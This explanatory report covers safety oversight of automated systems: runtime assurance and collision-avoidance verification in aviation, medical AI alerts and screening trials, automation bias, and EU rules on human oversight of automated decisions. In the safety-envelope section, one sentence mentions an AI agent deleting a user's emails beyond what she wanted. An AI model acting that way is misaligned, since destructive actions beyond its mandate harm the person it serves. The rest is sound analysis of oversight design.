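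In testing that ended in 2010, the automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below about 0.18 percent per recovery, provided that the tests resembled real emergencies. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, but neither page is dated, so the counts may differ only because they were made at different times. The credit is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious, but a distracted pilot might have looked up in time without the system. The Air Force was still upgrading the system in 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

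### Sharing control with the pilot

Auto GCAS takes over completely for a few seconds. Other software intervenes gradually, which suits pilots who need to fly close to a limit for a long time. In September 2024 a team tested such a program, called Guardrails, on a modified F-16 in California. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup:

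command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

When the plane is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. As the plane nears the edge of its recovery region, λ rises towards 1.

The backup manoeuvre was a level U-turn. Its radius is V² ÷ (g × tan φ), where V is the plane's speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and φ is the bank angle. The pilot feels a load of 1 ÷ cos φ, in multiples of gravity. At 200 m/s, a turn banked at 60 degrees has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres and a load of 2 g. Banking at 75 degrees cuts the radius to 1.1 kilometres but raises the load to 3.9 g. A harder backup turn therefore lets the pilot fly closer to a forbidden area before the software steps in.

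Over five flights, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, area and g-load. Guardrails kept the plane inside the altitude and area limits in every test. The load exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the program capped only the load it commanded and the plane did not follow those commands perfectly. The overshoots were harmless here, but they show why engineers leave a margin between the software's limit and a load that would hurt someone.

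A human flew the plane in all these tests, although the aircraft can also carry an AI pilot. The method should in theory work for either, since it does not depend on where the commands come from.

### Neural networks for avoiding other aircraft

Engineers have also tried to prove that a trained system is safe by itself. The most studied example is a program for avoiding mid-air collisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration has developed a family of such systems called ACAS X. Its designers had a computer work out the best advice for each situation in advance, using a model of how aircraft move, and stored the answers in large tables instead of writing a rule for every encounter.

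The tables for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, about 3 megabytes in total, to imitate the tables. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft reach similar heights. In simulation, such networks did about as well as the tables, according to *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021). But *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that nobody had proved the networks could never cause a collision.

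Much of the early work proved facts about a network's individual outputs, for example that it never advises "carry on" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. These *open-loop* proofs are useful, but they can't rule out a collision, because advice that looks sensible at every moment, first left and then right as the other aircraft moves, can still lead to one. Ruling out a collision requires a *closed-loop* proof, which covers the motion of both aircraft throughout the encounter.

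In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove the networks safe by working backwards. They divided all possible positions and speeds into small cells, started from the cells in which the aircraft collide, and looked for earlier cells from which the networks' advice led there. The networks would be safe if no encounter could begin in such a cell, but some could. Bak and Tran then made the cells smaller to check whether their approximation was to blame, and found collisions with the original networks too. These networks imitate an early prototype, so the result does not show that the ACAS X tables are unsafe.

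Later work has produced partial proofs of safety. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks whether a network ever breaks a set of rules for vertical avoidance that other researchers had already proved safe for an unlimited time. The check found the network safe for two kinds of advice, "do not climb" and "do not descend", and took about 20 minutes for each. When a network fails, the method can list all the situations in which it fails, and engineers could keep the network out of them.

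Some of these studies, including *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), used simplified open-source imitations of ACAS X because parts of the real system were not public. The proofs assume that the positions and speeds of both aircraft are correct, so a verified network can still give fatal advice if a sensor reports the other plane in the wrong place.

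### Safety envelopes and circuit breakers

Altitude limits on an F-16 and rules that halt a stock exchange can both stop a fast system without waiting for a person, though they have little else in common. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) argues that requiring human approval for each decision often defeats the purpose of using machine learning, since speed is a large part of its appeal. He compares two ways of limiting such a system.

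A *provable safety envelope* is a set of limits within which the system can do as it likes, because someone has proved that it cannot cause the accident in question. Manheim's example is a rule for driverless cars under which each car must keep far enough back to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as physically possible. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the rear car takes half a second to respond, and it can brake at 6 m/s² while the front car can brake at 8. The gap must be at least

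30 × 0.5 + 30² ÷ (2 × 6) − 30² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 34 metres.

This is the pull-up formula minus the distance the front car covers while it stops. If all cars obey the full set of rules, they will not hit each other.

A *circuit breaker* stops a system when some number gets too high or too low, without any model of how harm occurs. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when the S&P 500 share index falls by 7 percent in a day. The rule is easy to write and works regardless of what caused the fall. But it may halt a market that is falling for good reason, and it does not stop a trading program that cheats others while keeping prices within the limit.

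Safety envelopes and circuit breakers both need something to measure. An altimeter measures how close an aircraft is to the ground, but no instrument measures whether a benefit claimant meant to deceive, so no safety envelope could have kept Michigan's MiDAS from making false accusations. A circuit breaker might have limited the damage by pausing the program once its fraud findings rose far above the usual number, but only because the number of findings is a rough sign of trouble. Similarly, a cap of 20 deletions an hour could have protected Summer Yue's inbox from her agent without any judgement about which emails mattered.

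The envelope also requires known dynamics, meaning that engineers can predict how the system and its surroundings will respond. They know how fast an F-16 can climb far better than they know what a pedestrian will do next. A circuit breaker does not require known dynamics, but it provides no guarantee.

Finally, a fail-safe needs a safe state to switch to, such as a stopped train or a closed trading system. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues propose trained systems that withhold an answer when it is likely to be wrong, so that the rest of the machine can take precautions. They note that an aircraft, unlike a train, cannot respond by shutting down. It needs a way to carry on without the answer, such as flying level or circling over open ground, and enough fuel and height to do so.

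Manheim proposes a compromise for systems that nobody can model well enough for a proof. People would set the limits and revise them as conditions change, helped by software that flags unusual behaviour. This would give them hours or days for each decision instead of seconds. In 2018 he admitted that he knew of no such system, and the idea depends partly on detecting unfamiliar situations, which no method does perfectly. People at Waymo set a similar limit when they took its cars off freeways, but only after the software had failed and driven cars into construction zones.

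### European rules for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI in aviation by how much authority it leaves to people. Its 2023 roadmap for AI sets out three levels, each with two parts:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Provides or improves information | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Suggests decisions or actions | Decides and acts |
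| 2A | Carries out tasks that the person assigns | Directs the AI and can override it |
| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal and makes some decisions | Shares the work and can take over |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Can override the AI |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Cannot override the AI |

A machine-learning version of Auto GCAS would probably belong at level 3A, since the pilot can interrupt a recovery. Level 3B is for decisions that nobody can override, such as those that keep an aircraft safe after its human supervisor has lost control of it. A higher level means less human authority but not necessarily more danger, because an unconscious pilot cannot use an override.

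In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed guidance on how companies can show that AI in aviation is trustworthy, and it took comments until February 2026. The draft covers levels 1 and 2, and the agency planned a further proposal to apply it to particular parts of aviation. EASA left level 3, where people can do least to correct a mistake, for later. Engineers who want to put a trained system in charge of an aircraft can work from a technical standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, which the standards organisation ASTM issued in 2017 and revised in 2021.

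## Medical alerts, screening and diagnosis

Few medical decisions have a limit as clear as an aircraft's minimum height, so hospitals can rarely rely on a simple automatic rule for safety. They divide the work between clinicians and machine-learning systems. Epic's sepsis model raises alerts for clinicians to act on. In Swedish breast screening, software selects the X-rays that need a second radiologist. Some programs for diabetic eye disease produce a result without a doctor.

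### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so a few hours' warning can help. In 2018 the American health-records company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, a trained system that repeatedly calculates a risk score from a patient's record. If the score passes the hospital's threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or dismiss the alert.

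*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, reports that hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis model before anyone had independently evaluated it. In an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, published by Wong, Otles and colleagues in 2021, the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply that for every 1,000 stays, the model flagged about 22 patients with sepsis, missed about 44, and flagged about 160 who did not have sepsis.

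Clinicians could dismiss the 160 false alerts, though doing so took time and attention. The model raised no alert for the 44 patients it missed, so clinicians had to notice the illness themselves. They also could not easily see how poor the model was because, as Sánchez points out, they see alerts one patient at a time. A nurse may remember that most alerts were false, but has no way to count the patients the model never flagged.

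The model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, which may have been part of the problem. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order may come too late to help.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. One of its measures, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The original model's AUC was 0.63 in the 2021 study.

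| Measure, across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version is clearly better, but at least 74 percent of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged across hospitals from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected, or raise many more alerts.

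The burden looks heavier when counted in alerts instead of patients, because the software recalculates each score every 15 minutes and one patient can trigger many alerts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours. Another evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found about 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

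When the new version was right, it typically flagged the patient 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. That is enough time to matter, but Wong and colleagues did not test whether patients did better. Their definition of sepsis also required an order for antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If an alert led a doctor to order both, the alert could help create the case it was then counted as predicting correctly. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases.

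By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

Alerts are more useful when a clinician can check them quickly. In a trial at four stroke centres, software looked for blocked arteries on brain scans and messaged the treatment team. The software cut the time to treatment by about 11 minutes among 243 patients, according to Sánchez. A doctor can confirm a blocked artery by looking at the scan, but confirming sepsis generally means examining the patient and waiting for test results.

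### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to look at the images before switching on the software's marks around suspicious spots. They were also told to recall women in roughly the riskiest 1 percent for further tests, unless the finding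 was an obvious false alarm.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI support found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. The bottom row, from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, shows *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. These cancers tend to be more aggressive. They are an important check on a system that reduces the number of readers, because a cancer that the only radiologist misses may show up later as an interval cancer.

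The trial's main aim was to show that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate 12 percent lower with AI support, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial met its aim but did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

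With AI support, the share of all cancers that screening caught, its *sensitivity*, rose from 73.8 percent (262 of 355) to 80.5 percent (338 of 420). This is good news, but while screening found 76 more cancers, only 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found in later rounds, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women had treatment they did not need.

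Radiologists often overrode the software. They recalled only 38.9 percent of the 655 women in the highest-risk group, rejecting the software's strongest warnings for about 400 women. Recalling the whole group would have raised the number of recalls by 36 percent. When the software failed to analyse an examination, which happened 342 times, the trial fell back on the ordinary reading by two radiologists.

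A radiologist who knows an examination has a low score may look less carefully. The trial's designers wanted the scores to influence readers to raise fewer false alarms in the low-risk group and miss fewer cancers in the high-risk group. But if the software underrates a certain kind of tumour, its score could mislead the only person who looks at the image. Radiologists with AI support found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 under standard reading. Chance could easily explain that difference, and the interval-cancer result suggests that any additional missed cancers were few overall.

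The trial used one AI product and one manufacturer's X-ray machines in one part of Sweden. Many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method, and the software has since changed. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version gave its top score to 93.5 percent of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but did no better on interval cancers.

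A system that decides who gets more attention can also rank people by the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues used data on 49,618 people to examine an American program that selected patients for extra care. The program predicted future health spending as a stand-in for illness. It gave Black patients lower priority than equally ill white patients because less money was spent on their care. Sánchez reports that in a simulation, predicting illness directly raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A doctor could hardly have discovered this problem from one patient's score. A patient whom the program ranked low might get no extra attention, whereas in MASAI a radiologist still read every woman's images.

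### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Patients with poorly controlled diabetes should have their eyes checked at least once a year, but only about half do, according to *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a system from the company IDx that examines photographs of the retina in an ordinary clinic. The system determines whether the patient has more than mild disease, and no eye specialist reviews the result.

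The approval relied on a trial with 900 people who had diabetes and no known eye disease. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that the system detected 87.2 percent of people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it. If 240 of 1,000 patients with readable photographs had more than mild disease, the system would find 209 of them, miss 31, and wrongly refer about 70 of the other 760 patients.

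The disease usually progresses slowly, so the next annual screening may still catch a missed case. But a patient with an unusual-looking retina might be missed every year, because a trained system's mistakes tend to cluster in similar cases. The 70 needless referrals are easier to correct, because an eye specialist will examine those patients.

The system could analyse the photographs of 96.1 percent of participants. For the rest, the low-harm response is to take another photograph or refer the patient to a person. Scotland's national screening programme, for example, examines patients with a microscope called a slit lamp when their photographs are unusable. Treating an unreadable image as normal would be unsafe. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports that, of 3,567 people with unreadable images at their first screening, 10 percent had signs of the disease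 at the next one and 28 percent had unreadable images again. They were older than other patients, with an average age of 72, so a system that skipped them would fail older people in particular.

The smartphone system in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* prompts the operator to retake a poor photograph, but it also grades every image, however bad. The software around the trained system has to withhold grades for poor images, because a hurried operator could otherwise use them.

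### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced the first state-approved programme in the United States that lets AI take part in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The company Doctronic runs the system, which can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Renewal is a cautious place to start because a clinician originally chose the drug and the patient has already taken it.

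Utah's AI system for renewing prescriptions must confirm the patient's identity and check for reasons the drug might be unsafe. It cannot renew high-risk drugs and must refer uncertain cases to a clinician, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that doctors also review the system's decisions for the first 250 patients.

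By the rule of three, even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among those 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.2 percent. With 250 patients spread over 192 drugs, the review averaged 1.3 patients per drug, so it provides very little evidence about most individual drugs.

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Without a doctor, the system would therefore have renewed about six or seven prescriptions per 100 requests against the reviewer's judgement, though some of those disagreements may have been minor. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Because doctors were still reviewing its recommendations, the results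 do not show how the system performs without them. The state has begun an independent review.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considers whether the system should need access to patients' health records. Without them, the system may miss a drug that the patient forgot to mention. But a refusal can also harm patients, for instance if someone runs out of blood-pressure tablets. When information is missing, the safest response is often to refer the patient quickly to a clinician rather than refuse automatically.

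### How wrong advice affects clinicians

A clinician can make up for a system's mistakes only by noticing them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion called BI-RADS. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each, but the researchers had written the suggestions. All of the first 10 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

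| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists wrongly rated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Their decisions had no consequences for patients, though, and 30 percent of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than in systems that hospitals use. If only 2 percent were wrong and radiologists reacted in the same way, the wrong suggestions would lower the very experienced group's overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. But radiologists might react differently, since people tend to watch less carefully for rarer mistakes. The experiment also had no unaided readings, so it does not show whether the suggestions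 made radiologists better or worse overall.

An AI can also mislead mammogram readers by failing to flag a cancer. In an eye-tracking experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent. They also spent less time looking at the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The experiment was small and contained unusually many AI errors.

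Other evidence suggests that advice can help more than it hurts. In a 2025 study of people interpreting X-rays, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, so participants gain on average if the AI is right more than 26 percent of the time (4.8 ÷ (13.4 + 4.8)). Students gained 13.0 points from correct advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, so for them the AI must be right more than 42 percent of the time. These calculations treat a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, which they usually are not.

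Training may not protect doctors from wrong AI advice. In a trial described by Sánchez, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model. Those who received deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. In another experiment, doctors did about as badly with wrong advice whether they were told it came from a human expert or an AI, so part of the problem is how people take advice from anyone.

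Research from 2026 makes automation bias look more manageable. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who changed their ratings after seeing AI output said it had shown them something they had overlooked about as often as they said they had deferred to it. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. The final MASAI results show that AI can benefit real screening even though readers are susceptible to its mistakes. The MASAI radiologists looked at the images before they saw the software's marks, which may have helped.

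### Whether doctors lose skill

Clinicians who depend on a system may get worse at working without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

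Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared unaided colonoscopies from before and after four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021. After its introduction, the centres used AI only on some days. The same 19 experienced doctors performed all the examinations studied, 795 from the three months before and 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

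Loss of skill or attention could explain this, but so could a change in the patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Since the AI normally raises detection, this low rate makes it more plausible that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not rule out other differences between the earlier and later patients.

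A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 examinations.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
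| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. However, the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Some inexperienced doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and all of them were gaining practice throughout.

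The two studies may also measure different things. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline could be temporary. A doctor used to the AI's marks might search less thoroughly on a day without them but readjust within weeks. If so, the decline would be less of a concern for a hospital that stops using AI permanently than for one whose AI fails for an afternoon.

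### When the system alone does better

In the studies so far, clinicians could usually check the AI's output by looking at a marked spot, but a full diagnosis is harder to check. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written descriptions of difficult cases and randomly let half of them use GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, alongside their usual reference sources. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could explain. Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on the same cases.

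The doctors therefore had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them. Perhaps they asked GPT-4 poor questions, or rejected correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. The trial tested neither explanation. Sánchez also suggests that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so doctors cannot easily tell when they should accept it over their own.

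The trial used only six cases, and somebody had already selected and written down the relevant facts. With a real patient, a doctor has to find those facts by asking questions and examining the patient. Sánchez's search up to August 2026 found no other randomised trial of such open-ended diagnosis, though he selected the studies alone and did not aim to find them all. Newer models are much more capable than GPT-4, which could widen the gap between the model and the doctor, but better ways of presenting their answers could help doctors use them.

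### The value of a clinician's override

The Swedish radiologists spared hundreds of women further tests by rejecting most of the strongest warnings, which is a good reason to keep the override. Another is that a hospital that had relied on the early sepsis model alone to choose whom to treat would have left two-thirds of sepsis patients without timely treatment. Clinicians can also notice signs that are missing from the record, such as a patient suddenly looking grey and confused.

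But clinicians can also override a correct warning. In the comparison of software versions mentioned above, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 45 percent of interval cancers, which are by definition cancers that screening missed. Radiologists could not recall every woman with a top score, because about a tenth of all women get one and only about 2 percent are normally recalled. Still, some of the missed cancers were probably visible, and a radiologist who trusted the software more might have found them. Overrides help only if doctors correct more mistakes than they introduce, a condition worked out in a later section.

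Requiring a doctor can also keep people from getting care at all. Suppose 240 of 1,000 people with diabetes have eye disease that needs treatment. If only half of the 1,000 ever reach a specialist, even a perfect specialist will find only about 120 cases. A system that detects 87.2 percent of cases and reaches 90 percent of the people will find about 188, so requiring a specialist would leave about 68 more people with undetected disease. The argument is much weaker for sepsis, because the patients are already in hospital with clinicians nearby.

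Override may work better if clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the system's, so that its suggestion cannot shape their first impression. Dratsch has also recommended showing how confident the system is and making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. However, accountability can push doctors either to accept or to reject the system's advice, since they may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow wrong advice, or for ignoring advice that was correct.

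Some failures require the hospital, rather than an individual doctor, to override the system. A hospital can compare thousands of sepsis alerts with what happened to the patients, then change the alert threshold or switch the model off. If doctors noted why they rejected the system's suggestions, the hospital could also check which kinds of rejection had been right, and give doctors more say in those cases and the system more say in others.

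## Laws that require human oversight, and whether it works

Hospitals can largely decide how much weight to give a clinician's judgement. European Union law requires a person to be involved in many other serious decisions, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job or a welfare payment, but it cannot guarantee that the person will notice when the software is wrong.

### What European law requires

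The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result.

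An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU largely prevented this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score. SCHUFA would not explain the score in detail and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank could not explain it and SCHUFA could say that it had not made the decision.

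The court did not define "strongly". The case was fairly easy because the German judges who referred it had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. A lender that often accepts people with poor scores after looking at their payslips would have a better argument that its staff make the decision.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the design of software as well as its use. It classes certain uses as high-risk, and Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to stop the system in a safe state. When a system identifies people at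 a distance by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can exempt the police and border authorities.

The organisation that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

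The GDPR and the AI Act cover different cases. The table shows how they would apply to systems like those in earlier sections if those systems operated in the EU.

| System | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Rarely, because most mistakes have minor effects | No |
| Trained model that flags benefit claims | Yes, if staff add nothing of substance to the decision | Probably |
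| Trained model that flags card fraud | Possibly, if it cuts off someone's account | No, because the Act exempts fraud detection from its rules on credit scoring |
| Hand-written benefit rules, as in MiDAS | Yes, if staff add nothing of substance to the decision | Probably not |
| Diagnostic software | Only if it decides without a clinician | Usually, as part of a medical device |
| Driverless car or aircraft | Rarely | Only indirectly, through transport law |

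The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote. Article 14 would therefore probably not have covered MiDAS and Robodebt, although they harmed far more people than most trained systems have. Article 22 of the GDPR fills part of this gap because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

Article 14 has also not yet taken effect. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, which according to the National Law Review include those for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply to AI in regulated products such as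 medical devices from August 2, 2028. Companies that have lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless they significantly change its design. Many people will therefore deal with systems outside Article 14 for years after it starts to apply.

### Approving decisions and supervising systems

A bank that uses software to process loan applications could require a clerk to click "approve" before each decision letter goes out, or it could send each letter after ten minutes unless the clerk stops it. If the clerk goes to lunch, letters stop under the first design but keep going out under the second.

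Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that lawyers and engineers often confuse two different kinds of role. A clerk who approves a decision is a "gate", a necessary part of the process that produces it. A clerk who can veto a decision is a "switch" outside that process. In the terms used so far, the gate is in the loop and the switch is on the loop. They place human oversight on the loop and define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially.

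On this view, a clerk who approves every letter without reading it is in the loop but does not oversee the system. Baum and Laux think such a clerk could still satisfy the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, since the decision is no longer "solely" automated. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, so they conclude that a well-prepared supervisor under that law may protect people better than a formal approver under the GDPR.

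European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that token human review does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it.

When the person is absent or overloaded, a gate holds the decision back, whereas a switch lets it go ahead. A gate is therefore usually safer for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as ending a family's benefit, but not for an urgent payment.

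The person who handles individual cases is often also expected to report flaws in the software. A clerk who must get 200 applications through by the end of the day is badly placed to report that the software has a flaw and should be switched off. Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent look for such flaws by reviewing patterns across many decisions. They also count setting limits in advance as a form of human control. For example, nobody can veto an emergency stop as it happens, but a person can adjust how readily a car brakes and revise the setting after seeing how it performs.

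### Whether people improve the decisions

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, the paper used *Hedges' g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, a value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

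| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, for tasks of making decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks of creating content | +0.19 |

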